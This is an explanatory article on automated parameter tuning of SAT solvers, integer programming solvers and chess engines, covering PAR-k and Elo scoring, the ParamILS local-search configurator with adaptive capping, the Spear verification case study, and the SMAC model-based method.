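# Automated parameter tuning of SAT solvers, integer programming solvers and chess engines

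## What solvers and engines leave to be tuned, and how success is scored

Automated parameter tuning uses one program to choose the settings of another. The tuning program, or configurator, runs the target program many times under different settings, measures the results and returns the best settings it found. Since the 2000s, researchers and developers have applied it to solvers, which answer logical or optimization problems, and to engines, which play games such as chess. Both have dozens to hundreds of parameters, which are settings that change how the program works but not the rules of the problem it works on. A configuration assigns a value to every parameter. Solvers and engines have improved steadily over the same years, and it is not obvious how much of that improvement came from better settings and how much from new ideas. The answer depends on what the parameters do and on the units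 used to measure progress.

### Three programs and their settings

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Take the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃), in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and each bracket is a clause. If the solver first tries x₁ = false, the first clause forces x₂ to be true and the second forces it to be false. From this conflict the solver derives a new clause, x₁ by itself, which permanently rules out x₁ = false. It sets x₁ to true, the third clause forces x₃ to be true, and the formula holds whatever x₂ is. Solvers treat industrial formulas in the same way, with some additions that *G-RRM* (2026) describes. A scoring rule picks the next variable, the solver can jump back over several decisions at once after a conflict, and from time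 to time it restarts, dropping its current assignments but keeping its scores and its most useful learned clauses. The interval between restarts is a parameter. In Kissat, which dominated the yearly SAT Competition from 2020 to 2022, the base restart interval can range from 1 to 10,000, and the default is 1. ManKier's *kissat*, a copy of the program's manual page from October 2025, lists 158 options, a few of which only affect what the program prints. Many of the rest govern simplification. *CaDiCaL 2.0* (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2024) describes a related solver whose main loop regularly interrupts the search to simplify the formula. Each simplification technique needs some rule for when to start and how much effort to spend.

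A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver maximizes or minimizes a quantity under constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the problem is to maximize 5x + 4y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, with x and y whole and not negative. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves an easier problem called a relaxation. Its best point is x = 3, y = 1.5, with a value of 21. Rounding y down gives 19, but the best whole-number solution is x = 4, y = 0, with a value of 20. To find it, the solver can branch, which means solving one copy of the problem with y ≤ 1 and another with y ≥ 2, and splitting these further as needed. It can also add a cut, a new constraint that removes the fractional point but no whole-number solution. Adding the cut x + y ≤ 4 here moves the relaxation's best point to x = 4, y = 0. One cut is not always enough, and each one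 makes every later relaxation larger, so solvers have parameters for how hard to look for cuts. The *Parameter Reference* for Gurobi, a commercial solver, lists a Cuts setting that runs from 0 (none) to 3 (very aggressive), with a default of −1 that leaves the choice to the program. The open-source solver SCIP instead limits the number of cuts, by default to 2,000 at the first relaxation and 100 at later ones, according to the list of solver defaults in *LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP* (2025).

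A chess engine searches a tree of moves and replies, scores each position at the edge of the tree, and passes the scores back on the assumption that each side picks its best move. In the traditional design, the score is a sum of weighted features. If a bishop counts 330 and a knight 320, in hundredths of a pawn, then a position in which White has a bishop against Black's knight, with everything else equal, scores +10 for White. Lowering the bishop to 310 changes the score to −10, and the engine will avoid exchanges that it used to play. The search also has parameters. For example, a typical rule skips a position near the edge of the tree if its score plus a fixed margin falls short of the best line found so far. If the margin is too small, the engine misses sound sacrifices, and if it is too large, the engine wastes time on hopeless lines. Stockfish, the strongest engine, removed its hand-written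 scoring in version 16.1 and now scores positions entirely with neural networks, whose weights come from training, but its search still has margins to set.

### The configuration problem

Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, in *ParamILS*, gave the task a formal statement, and a later survey by Schede, Brandt and colleagues (2022), *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration*, keeps most of its notation. The ingredients are a target program A, a space Θ of allowed configurations, a distribution D of problem instances, a distribution S of random seeds, a captime κ after which a run stops and counts as unsolved, and a function o that assigns a cost to a single run. With the mean as the statistic of interest, the cost of a configuration θ is

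c(θ) = E[ o(θ, s, π, κ) ], with instance π drawn from D and seed s drawn from S,

and the goal is a θ in Θ for which c(θ) is lowest. For a solver the cost is usually running time. For an engine one can read "instance" as an opening position and an opponent, and cost as points lost. Nobody knows D exactly, so in practice a finite set of instances stands in for it, and Hutter and colleagues hold back half of their instances to check the result, because the score on the instances used for tuning is biased.

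The space Θ mixes parameters of different kinds. Schede and colleagues count 41 in Glucose, another SAT solver. Preprocessing is categorical, either on or off. The random frequency ranges from 0, where the solver always follows its own heuristic, to 1, where it assigns variables at random. Two other numbers jointly control restarts, and a poor pairing can make the restarts ineffective even if each value looks reasonable alone. Some parameters are also conditional. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) explains that a heuristic's settings have no effect unless another parameter switches that heuristic on. Even with continuous values rounded to a few levels, 76 parameters of the commercial MIP solver CPLEX allow 1.9 × 10⁴⁷ configurations, according to *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012). That count rightly leaves out settings such as the gap at which the solver accepts a solution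 as optimal, because changing them can make the solver faster by letting it stop at a worse answer.

Because c has no formula, a configurator can't follow its slope downhill as one does in training a neural network. It can only run the program and look at the outcome. Categorical parameters have no slope in any case, and even a small change to a numerical parameter, such as the restart interval, can alter one early decision and with it the whole search that follows. Lecture slides on *ParamILS* call solver performance "extremely volatile" and warn that the cost may jump between neighbouring values.

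The runs are also noisy. Many solvers make random choices, so the same configuration takes different times on the same instance with different seeds. Running times also vary far more between instances than they do between configurations on most instances. Developers therefore repeat runs. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) tested each of 349 mixed-integer linear programs with three seeds.

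Runs can also take a long time. SAT and integer programming are hard in the worst case, and a run that has used an hour may be about to finish or may need another year. The SAT Competition stops runs after 5,000 seconds. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) allows 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, on a set of hard verification problems. In the SCIP test, 158 of 1,046 valid runs of the new version failed to finish within 5,400 seconds. At the full limit, those failures alone come to about 237 hours, or ten days on one machine, for one configuration. Configurators save time by cutting poor runs short, but a run that is stopped early gives only a lower bound on its true time. *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates* (2017) lists this complication among the differences between this problem and tuning machine-learning models.

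### Scoring solvers: PAR-k

An average over runs has to include the unsolved ones somehow. The usual device is the penalized average running time, PAR-k, which counts each unsolved run as k times the captime. If T is the captime, n the number of runs and u the number unsolved, then

PAR-k = (total time of the solved runs + k · T · u) / n.

Suppose the captime is 5,000 seconds, and configuration A solves four instances in 20, 150, 900 and 2,930 seconds and fails on a fifth. The solved runs total 4,000 seconds, so PAR-2 is (4,000 + 10,000) / 5 = 2,800. Configuration B solves all five, in 1,500, 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 4,500 seconds.

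| Configuration | Solved | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | PAR-10 | Shifted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 1,800 | 2,800 | 10,800 | 529 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,518 |

A wins under PAR-1, while B wins narrowly under PAR-2 and by a factor of four under PAR-10. The last column is the measure that Hojny and colleagues use for SCIP, which adds a small shift (one second) to every time, takes the geometric mean, and subtracts the shift again. With the unsolved run counted at the captime, A wins on this measure by a factor of nearly five, because a drop from 1,500 seconds to 20 counts for far more in a geometric mean than in an ordinary average.

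A configurator that minimizes PAR-10 therefore favors, above all, configurations that do not fail. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) notes that PAR-2 is a standard score in the SAT Competitions, while the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge and Hutter and colleagues used PAR-10. Hutter and colleagues also tried the median, but obtained configurations that timed out on a large minority of instances, because those timeouts do not affect the median.

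The choice of k matters less when one method solves more instances and solves them faster. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three approaches on 240 instances with a captime of 300 seconds. Their order is the same for k = 1, 2 and 10, but the best approach beats the worst by a factor of 3.6 under PAR-1 (54 against 196 seconds) and 5.3 under PAR-10 (358 against 1,895). A reported speedup therefore means little without its k and captime. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, would replace the penalty with a utility function, in which users state how much an answer is worth to them after a minute, an hour or a day. That objective is better founded, but many users will find it hard to specify, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge.

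### Scoring engines: Elo

For engines the scale is Elo, on which the difference d between two ratings predicts the expected score of the higher-rated player, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 2 points predicts 50.29%. Developers of a top engine now try to detect gains of about 2 points.

The number of games needed to detect a small gain depends on how much a single result varies. *Useful data*, a page from Stockfish's wiki, records a match of 25,892 games between a version with endgame tables and one without: 4,084 wins, 3,298 losses and 18,510 draws, a difference of 10.55 ± 2.25 Elo. These counts give a standard deviation of about 0.27 for one game's score. After N games the average score has a standard error of 0.27/√N, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. The margin shrinks to 0.0029, the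 effect of 2 Elo, at about 33,000 games. A true 2-Elo gain would exceed that margin only half the time, and detecting it four times in five takes about 67,000 games. Draws make results less variable, and without them the 33,000 would rise to about 116,000. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* similarly gives "up to several tens of thousands" as the practical requirement for close opponents. A single game takes little computing time compared with a hard SAT run, but it provides very little information. At three minutes each, 33,000 games would keep one processor core busy for more than two months.

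Stockfish's developers run these tests on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, and have ways to reduce the number of games needed. White's advantage in human tournament games is worth about 35 Elo, according to Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. This is many times the effect the tests are meant to detect, so Fishtest scores games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* says this takes substantially fewer games than counting wins, draws and losses singly. Fishtest also uses a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses as games come in and stops once the evidence favours one strongly enough. For short games the two hypotheses are gains of 0 and 2 points, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. The points are on a normalized scale, so the expected length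 of a test doesn't depend on how often games end in draws.

### Defaults and workloads

Tuning can mean two different activities. In default tuning, developers choose the settings that ship with the program and serve every user. In workload tuning, someone chooses settings for the particular family of instances that a solver has to handle, or even for a single instance. Kissat's restart interval is an example of both. Its default is 1, but a preset for formulas that the user expects to be satisfiable raises it to 50 (and changes one other option). Similarly, Gurobi's *CliqueCuts* reports that aggressive use of one type of cut can help considerably on some large set partitioning models, in which each item must go into exactly one of many candidate groups. The default remains automatic, since a setting that helps those models may well slow down others. Hutter and colleagues observe that end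 users often know little about the parameters and keep the defaults.

Histories of progress in solvers and engines almost always compare successive versions at their default settings, so they include gains from tuning the defaults but miss gains from tuning for one user's workload. Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP 10.0 with SCIP 9.0 in this way and found the new version about 2% faster on mixed-integer linear programs. That figure would include any benefit from using a configurator to pick new defaults for version 10.0, but it would be the same even if a railway had tuned SCIP 9.0 to its own timetables and made it five times faster on them. The distinction hardly matters in chess, because every user has the engine play the same game and gains from tuning go into the next release. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, and Stockfish 19 up to 44 over version 18, and both figures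 include any tuning done in between.

The record of improvements includes default tuning, but mixed with everything else, and a new idea usually comes with a parameter to set. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* introduces a new way of deciding which learned clauses to keep. It has one parameter, whose best value turned out to be 4,096 in Kissat and 2,048 in the older solver MiniSat. The main comparisons use those values, so the measured gain comes partly from the idea and partly from the search for the best value. The tuning share of an improvement is the part due to automated search over parameters. For engines, it can be defined narrowly, leaving out the trained weights of neural networks, or broadly, counting them because training is also an automated search for good numbers. The two definitions can give enormously different results for an engine that scores positions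 entirely by network.

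## ParamILS: local search that cuts losing runs short

Before automated tuning, developers tuned solvers by hand, mostly by changing one parameter, rerunning a few test problems, keeping the change if the times improved, and repeating until nothing helped. ParamILS (iterated local search in parameter configuration space) automates that routine. Hutter, Hoos and Stützle introduced it in 2007 in *Automatic Algorithm Configuration based on Local Search*, and the longer 2009 paper by Hutter and colleagues added a way to stop hopeless runs early.

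Earlier automated tuners could not handle a solver with dozens of parameters, some of them choices between whole heuristics. *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (Birattari, Stützle and colleagues, 2002) presented F-Race, which runs all candidate configurations on one instance after another, ranks them on each, and drops a candidate once its ranks are significantly worse than the leader's. F-Race has to start with a complete list of candidates, and published experiments with it stopped at around 1,200 configurations. *Fine-Tuning of Algorithms Using Fractional Experimental Designs and Local Search* (Adenso-Díaz and Laguna, 2006) described CALIBRA, which combines designed experiments with local search but accepts at most five parameters, all of which must have ordered values.

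### One parameter at a time

Two configurations are neighbours if they differ in exactly one parameter. The search then goes as follows.

1. ParamILS compares the default configuration with ten random ones and starts from the best.
2. It tries the neighbours in random order and moves to the first one that performs at least as well. It repeats this from the new configuration until no neighbour qualifies, which means it has reached a local optimum.
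3. It makes three random changes in a row, whether or not they help. This step is the perturbation.
4. It runs the local search of step 2 again from wherever the perturbation led.
5. It compares the new local optimum with the previous one and keeps the better of the two.
6. With a probability of 1% it discards the result of step 5 and jumps to a random configuration. Then it returns to step 3, until the time budget runs out.

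ParamILS keeps track of the best configuration found so far, called the incumbent, and returns it at the end. If a parameter has no effect because another one has switched its heuristic off, ParamILS skips the neighbours that differ only in that parameter.

ParamILS uses perturbation because parameters interact. Suppose a solver runs faster with both a shorter restart interval and a slower decay of its variable scores, but slower with either change alone. A developer who changes one setting at a time will never find the combination, while three random changes can land close enough for the local search to reach it. In the 2009 experiments, in all three SAT scenarios where the search had time for more than one round of steps 3 to 6, it found significantly better configurations than a plain local search that stopped at the first local optimum. The constants seem to matter less. The 2007 paper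 called ten, three and 1% "somewhat arbitrary", and when Hutter and colleagues later used ParamILS to tune its own constants, they got no statistically significant improvement.

### How many runs to spend on a comparison

Steps 1, 2 and 5 each compare two configurations to decide which is better, and the two variants of ParamILS do this differently. BasicILS(N) runs each configuration on the same N instances with the same random seeds and compares their average performance. Using the same instances removes one source of noise, since neither configuration can look better just because it was given easier problems.

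N is hard to choose. If N is small, the search tends to pick configurations that were merely lucky. Suppose 200 configurations are equally good, with running times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds, and each gets a single run. The shortest of the 200 times will average 10/200 = 0.05 seconds, so the apparent winner looks 200 times better than it is. Hutter and colleagues derived this in 2007, noting that the running times of real solvers are often not far from exponential. In the 2009 tests, BasicILS(1) once picked a configuration that did worse on new instances than the default.

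A large N makes the search very slow. A configuration of Spear, a SAT solver with 26 parameters, has roughly 150 neighbours. With N = 100, checking all of them once takes 15,000 runs, or more than four hours at one second each. On one of the two instance sets for Spear, BasicILS(100) did not complete its first round within its five-hour budget in any of 25 attempts.

FocusedILS avoids a fixed N by giving more runs to configurations that look promising. Write N(θ) for the number of runs that configuration θ has had so far, and ĉₙ(θ) for its average cost on the first n of them. Then θ₁ dominates θ₂ if

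N(θ₁) ≥ N(θ₂) and ĉₙ(θ₁) ≤ ĉₙ(θ₂), with n = N(θ₂).

θ₁ dominates θ₂ if it has had at least as many runs and does at least as well over all the instances that θ₂ has attempted. To compare two configurations, FocusedILS gives another run to the one with fewer runs, or one to each if they are level, until one dominates the other.

Suppose the current configuration has solved four instances in 2, 8, 5 and 9 seconds. A challenger that needs 3 seconds for the first instance loses at once, because the current configuration has more runs and was faster on the only instance they share. Another challenger takes 1, 6, 4 and 7 seconds. It is ahead after every run, and it wins after the fourth, when it has as many runs as the current configuration and a lower average. FocusedILS then gives the winner bonus runs, one for each configuration it has evaluated since the last improvement. The more configurations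 FocusedILS evaluates before finding an improvement, the more thoroughly it tests the winner, and the harder it becomes for a later challenger to displace that winner by luck.

Because a challenger has to lead from the first instance on, the rule immediately rejects a configuration that is excellent overall but happens to be slow on that instance. This does little harm when the instances are similar. Hutter and colleagues suspect that it explains why FocusedILS without capping did slightly worse on average than BasicILS(100) in both Spear scenarios, where the instances varied a lot, though neither difference was significant.

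They also prove that FocusedILS converges, meaning that the probability of finding the best configuration approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. The proof relies on the random jumps in step 6, which eventually reach every configuration as many times as needed. But Spear has 8.34 × 10¹⁷ configurations, so the chance that a given round jumps to one particular configuration is about 1 in 10²⁰, and five hours of tuning allowed at most about 200 rounds. The theorem shows that the method works in principle, but it can't be used to predict how good the result will be after a day.

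### Adaptive capping

Most challengers lose, and the bad ones take the longest to run. Adaptive capping stops a challenger's runs once they have taken long enough to show that it is worse, because the search doesn't require measuring how much worse.

Suppose the incumbent solved ten instances in a total of 50 seconds, an average of 5 seconds each. A challenger has used 38 seconds on the first three. It can use at most 12 more if it is to match the incumbent, so ParamILS limits the fourth run to 12 seconds, whatever the normal captime is. If the run reaches that limit, the challenger has used 50 seconds with at least six instances still to go. Those can only add time, so its average over the ten will be above 5 seconds and ParamILS can stop evaluating it.

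Capping saves more time when the captime is longer. With a captime of five seconds, a challenger that solves none of ten instances runs for at most 50 seconds even without capping. With a captime of one hour, it would run for ten hours, and capping cuts this to 50 seconds, a factor of 720. According to the ParamILS project page, capping had only a moderate effect in the 2009 experiments, which used captimes of seconds, but often reduces the necessary tuning budget by several orders of magnitude when captimes are hours long.

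Capping has two versions. Trajectory-preserving capping takes its time limit from the configuration the challenger is currently being compared with. It only stops runs when the outcome of the comparison is already certain, so BasicILS visits the same configurations in the same order as it would without capping, but faster. It can still allow long runs after a perturbation. If three random changes lead to a configuration that needs 2,000 seconds for the ten instances, each of its neighbours may also use up to 2,000 seconds, even though the incumbent needs only 50. Aggressive capping therefore adds a second limit, a multiple of the incumbent's time. Hutter and colleagues set the multiple to 2, so in this example every evaluation would stop at 100 seconds. If both configurations in a comparison hit the limit, the one that solved more instances wins, and ties go to the new one. Some of these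 comparisons will favour the wrong configuration, so the search can take a different path than it would without capping.

When BasicILS(100) tuned a local-search solver on graph-colouring problems, it completed an average of 3 rounds without capping, 12 with trajectory-preserving capping and 219 with aggressive capping. FocusedILS, which already drops most challengers after a few runs, completed 121, 166 and 244 rounds respectively. The gains were smaller in other scenarios, and close to zero for BasicILS on Spear, because the search hardly got past its first round with or without capping. Capping helps any method that compares running times. Even a purely random search could try 3.4 to 33 times as many configurations with it.

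Cutting runs off too early can make them all fail, which leaves the configurator no basis for choosing between configurations. In one of ten tuning runs for the integer programming solver CPLEX on a set of knapsack problems, aggressive capping stopped every solver run, and FocusedILS returned a configuration that could not solve any of the test instances. *On the Impact of the Cutoff Time* (2019) proves a similar result for a simplified ParamILS that tunes a simple randomized search on strings of n bits. If the captime is at most (n ln n)/2 steps, then almost certainly no run succeeds, every comparison is a tie, and the configurator ends up with a random parameter value, even if it makes polynomially many runs.

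### Results on two SAT solvers

The 2009 paper tested ParamILS on two SAT solvers, SAPS and Spear. SAPS is a local-search solver, which starts from a complete assignment and keeps changing variables until the formula holds, so it can find solutions but can't prove that there are none. It has four numerical parameters with seven values each, which gives 2,401 configurations. Spear is a tree-search solver that learns clauses from conflicts. The problems were graph colouring and quasigroup completion, in which the solver completes a partly filled square so that no symbol repeats in a row or column. For each solver and problem type, Hutter and colleagues used 1,000 instances for tuning and another 1,000 for testing. In each tuning run, ParamILS had five hours of processor time to minimise PAR-10, with a captime of five seconds.

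They repeated each tuning run 25 times and took the configuration that scored best on its tuning instances. The table gives that configuration's results on the test instances. The last two columns come from a second test with a one-hour limit per instance, and their times are averages over the instances that both configurations solved.

| Solver and problem | Default, PAR-10 (s) | Tuned, PAR-10 (s) | Default, one-hour limit | Tuned, one-hour limit |
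|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS, graph colouring | 20.41 | 0.26 | 531 s, 499 unsolved | 0.15 s, none unsolved |
| SAPS, quasigroups | 12.97 | 4.29 | 72 s, 149 unsolved | 0.17 s, 1 unsolved |
| Spear, quasigroups | 2.65 | 1.21 | 9.6 s, 1 unsolved | 0.85 s, none unsolved |
| Spear, graph colouring | 9.74 | 6.6 | 33 s, 3 unsolved | 17 s, 2 unsolved |

The speedup in the first row is about 80 with the five-second captime and 3,540 in the one-hour test. The first figure is lower because PAR-10 with a five-second captime counts a failure as 50 seconds, even if the default would have needed an hour. The one-hour test also shows that, at least here, configurations tuned on five-second runs also performed well on much longer ones.

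The search method accounts for surprisingly little of the speedup for SAPS. Its developers had set the defaults by hand in about a week, using prominent benchmark instances of the time, and those defaults were poor for these graph-colouring problems. A random search without capping cut the PAR-10 score on the tuning instances from 19.93 to 0.46, and BasicILS cut it to 0.38. With capping, random search came within 1% of BasicILS on graph colouring for both solvers. The local search made a clearer difference for SAPS on quasigroups, where random search remained 22% behind. The largest speedups in the table therefore mostly reflect how badly a default can fit a particular workload, and almost any systematic search would have found large gains there.

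The 2007 paper compared ParamILS directly with CALIBRA. On graph-colouring instances that had taken SAPS between 5 and 10 seconds, its median time fell from 5.60 seconds to 0.053 with CALIBRA and 0.043 with FocusedILS. The difference between the two is statistically significant but small compared with the gain from either. CALIBRA could not run on Sat4j, a tree-search solver with 11 parameters, four of them categorical. BasicILS cut Sat4j's median time from 7.02 seconds to 1.19, and FocusedILS cut it to 0.65.

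Results varied a good deal between tuning runs, so Hutter and colleagues made 25 of them. This raised the total to 125 processor hours for each row of the table, but the runs are independent and can be done in parallel. The ParamILS page describes a later study in which four parallel runs reached a given quality more than four times as fast as one. This is possible because a single run can get stuck for a long time, but all four rarely get stuck at once.

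### The Spear case

Quasigroups and small graphs are laboratory problems, but Domagoj Babić wrote Spear for practical use in Calysto, a tool that checks software for errors, such as the use of null pointers, without running it. In *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures*, Hutter, Babić and colleagues (2007) describe how Spear got its default settings and what happened when ParamILS replaced them.

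Once the first version worked, Babić spent a week speeding up its code and tuning about twenty search parameters, most of them constants scattered through the program. He collected several medium-sized instances that Spear could solve within 1,000 seconds and looked for the settings with the lowest total time. Babić and Hutter call this a "this should work" heuristic in *SPEAR Theorem Prover*, the solver's description for the 2007 SAT Competition. The work was slow and confusing. One instance took 0.34 seconds when the processor rounded numbers to 80 bits and more than 6,000 seconds at 64 bits, because tiny differences in the variables' scores had sent the search into another part of the tree. With the resulting settings, Spear was about as fast as MiniSat, a leading solver of the time, on hardware problems and easy software problems. But on the software instances that both could solve, Spear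 averaged 787 seconds and MiniSat 30. Babić had used only small software instances for tuning because the hard ones would have taken too long.

The version that ParamILS tuned had 26 parameters. Seven chose between heuristics (four of these had 20 options each), three switched optimizations on or off, and 16 were numerical. Allowing three to eight values for each numerical parameter gave 3.78 × 10¹⁸ combinations, or 8.34 × 10¹⁷ after removing those that differed only in parameters that had no effect.

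For the first tuning of Spear, Babić gave Hutter the program and rough parameter ranges but withheld the default settings. BasicILS ran for three days on 300 instances, mostly from earlier SAT competitions, with a captime of only 10 seconds. Babić expected the tuned settings to be too aggressive for hard problems, but they scaled better than his own. On test instances from the same mixture, the gain was a modest 21% in the geometric mean. Three versions of Spear then entered the 2007 SAT Competition. In the first round, the default version solved 82 instances and came 17th, and the tuned one solved 93 and came 8th. The third, to which the team had added computationally intensive simplification techniques with hand-set parameters, solved 99 and came 5th. Tuning alone thus accounts for 11 of the 17 additional instances.

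In the second stage, workload tuning, the team used 754 hardware verification instances from IBM and 604 software verification instances from Calysto, with half of each set for tuning and half for testing. Ten copies of FocusedILS ran in parallel with a captime of 300 seconds, for two days on the hardware set (20 processor days) and three days on the software set (30 processor days). The averages in the next table cover only the instances that each version solved, so a version that solves a few more hard instances can have a higher average time.

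| Version | Hardware: solved of 377 | Hardware: average (s) | Software: solved of 302 | Software: average (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat 2.0 | 289 | 360.9 | 302 | 161.3 |
| Spear, default | 287 | 340.8 | 298 | 787.1 |
| Spear, general tuning | 287 | 223.4 | 302 | 35.9 |
| Spear, workload tuning | 291 | 113.7 | 302 | 1.5 |

On the software instances that the default could solve, workload tuning cut the average runtime from 787 seconds to 1.35, a 583-fold speedup that later papers cite as "500-fold". The tuned solver solved every software instance in less than 20 seconds, including the four on which the default had run out of time. On the hardware instances, the corresponding averages were 341 and 75 seconds, a 4.5-fold speedup.

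These factors combine two effects. General tuning had already cut the software average from 787 seconds to 10 on the instances that the default solved, a factor of 78, and tuning for the workload contributed another factor of about 7. Most of the speedup therefore came from replacing a bad default with a better one, although the general tuning did include some of the workload, as 30 of the 406 instances in its pool came from Calysto. The speedup over MiniSat, which nobody had tuned for these problems, is a fairer measure of what users gained, and it is a little over 100. On hardware, workload tuning contributed more than general tuning, with a factor of 3 on top of the earlier 1.5.

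The winning settings also made some sense. For software, ParamILS chose to restart after only 50 conflicts, make no random decisions, and try "false" first for every variable. Calysto uses its formulas to check whether a pointer can be null, and a null pointer has all its bits false, so trying "false" first tests directly for the suspected error. For hardware, ParamILS chose less frequent restarts and about 5% random decisions at the start.

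Tuning changed the program as well as its settings. When Babić saw the first results, he exposed every constant in the code as a parameter and added new features with their own parameters. He had considered removing an early form of clause and variable elimination because it did not help consistently, but it proved effective once ParamILS had found settings for it. SATenstein, which KhudaBukhsh, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown presented in 2009, takes this further. It combines components from many existing local-search solvers in a single program with 41 parameters and 4.82 × 10¹² possible combinations, and uses FocusedILS to configure a solver for a given workload. Hutter and colleagues report that the resulting solvers beat all eleven leading local-search solvers they were compared with on each of six types of problem.

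### Later use and limits

ParamILS is still in use, mainly for solvers related to SAT. Jakubův et al. (2024), in *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*, used a system called Grackle to find settings for cvc5, a solver that extends SAT with arithmetic and other theories. Grackle builds a collection of complementary configurations and tunes each one with ParamILS or its successor, SMAC. The smaller of the two search spaces had 98 parameters and about 10³⁵ configurations. In *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026), an AI coding agent rewrote ParamILS in Rust, and the new version then tuned a solver for linear arithmetic. Its main additions are parallel evaluation of configurations and a database that stores every result, so it doesn't have to repeat runs when it returns to an earlier configuration.

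ParamILS has two built-in limits. The first is that it can only choose from a short list of values for each parameter. For Sat4j's first restart, the list was 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 conflicts. If the best value were 2,500, ParamILS would never try it. It also ignores the order of the list, so from 100 it is as likely to try 100,000 next as 200. A person has to choose the values sensibly, but this need not take long. Hutter and colleagues spent a single day with the manual to choose them for CPLEX.

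The second limit is that ParamILS builds no model of how the parameters affect running time. It uses the result of a run only when comparing the configuration tested in that run with another. If fifty configurations with a certain clause-deletion heuristic have all been slow, ParamILS will try a fifty-first just as readily, and adaptive capping only reduces the time wasted on it.

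## SMAC: predicting which settings are worth a run

SMAC (sequential model-based algorithm configuration) fits a statistical model to the results of all runs so far, predicts the running time of untried configurations, and uses the predictions to choose what to run next. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown presented it in *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration* (2011) as an alternative to their own ParamILS. Statisticians had long used such models to optimize functions that are slow to evaluate, but earlier versions for tuning programs accepted only numerical parameters and a single problem instance, so they could not handle a solver that offers a choice of heuristics and has to do well on a varied workload.

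### The loop

SMAC repeats three steps until its time budget runs out: it fits the model, uses the model to pick promising configurations, and races these against the incumbent.

The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree splits the past runs by questions such as "is preprocessing on?" or "is the restart interval above 50?" until it reaches small groups of runs with similar times. Trees can split on categorical parameters as easily as numerical ones. SMAC grows ten trees, each from a different random sample of the runs. It averages their predictions and uses the spread between them to measure uncertainty. SMAC predicts the logarithm of the running time because earlier work had found that this makes the models considerably more accurate.

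The trees can also split on features of the instance. Hutter and colleagues computed 126 features for each SAT formula, some of them from short trial runs of a solver, and 39 for each integer program, then reduced each set to seven numbers. To score a configuration, SMAC predicts its running time on every training instance and averages the results. The features help SMAC distinguish a bad configuration from one that was merely run on hard instances. For problems with no established features, Hutter and colleagues suggest using the default configuration's running time as a feature, which did surprisingly well in preliminary tests.

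SMAC ranks candidates by expected improvement, the average number of seconds by which a candidate would beat the incumbent if a slower result counts as zero. Let f be the incumbent's average running time, and let μ and σ² be the predicted mean and variance of the candidate's log running time. Then

EI(θ) = f · Φ(v) − exp(μ + σ²/2) · Φ(v − σ), with v = (ln f − μ)/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(v) is the predicted probability that the candidate is faster than the incumbent. A configuration can score well because the model expects it to be fast or because the model knows little about it. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown's extended version of the paper illustrates this with a single numerical parameter. The uncertainty grows with distance from the values already tried, and after a run at the most promising value it collapses there, which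 splits the promising region in two.

Calculating the expected improvement requires no solver runs, so SMAC can score thousands of configurations this way. It takes the ten highest-scoring configurations among those it has already run and improves each by local search, changing one parameter at a time as long as the score rises. It adds 10,000 random configurations to the results and sorts the whole list by score. It then alternates between trying the next configuration on the list and trying a new one drawn uniformly at random. These new random configurations provide unbiased data in case the model is wrong. They also ensure that SMAC, like FocusedILS, eventually finds the best configuration if the space is finite.

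The race starts with one more run of the incumbent, on an instance where it has had the fewest runs. SMAC then runs the challenger on one instance chosen at random from those the incumbent has been run on, then on two more, then four more, and so on. It rejects the challenger as soon as its average is worse than the incumbent's on the same instances, and makes it the new incumbent if it completes all of the incumbent's instances without falling behind. SMAC draws a new random order of instances for each race, so one unusual instance cannot distort every comparison, as it can in FocusedILS. It stops racing once the runs have taken as long as fitting and using the model did, but it always tries at least two challengers, one of them random.

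### One pass in numbers

Suppose the incumbent has solved three instances in 4, 16 and 10 seconds, so f = 10. The model gives these predictions for three configurations, where the predicted time is e^μ:

| Configuration | Predicted time | σ | Chance of beating 10 s | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 s | 0.1 | 85% | 1.03 s |
| B | 12 s | 1.0 | 43% | 1.93 s |
| C (random) | 30 s | 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.02 s |

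Setting A is very likely to be a small improvement. Setting B will probably be slower than the incumbent, but it has about a one in six chance of taking less than 4.4 seconds, which gives it the highest score.

SMAC first runs the incumbent on a fourth instance, which takes 14 seconds. It then runs B on the second instance, where B takes 9 seconds and the incumbent took 16. B takes 6 seconds on the first instance and 5 on the fourth, so its total for the three is 20 seconds, against 34 for the incumbent. SMAC then runs B on the remaining instance, which takes 8 seconds. B averages 7 seconds over the four instances and the incumbent averages 11, so B becomes the new incumbent.

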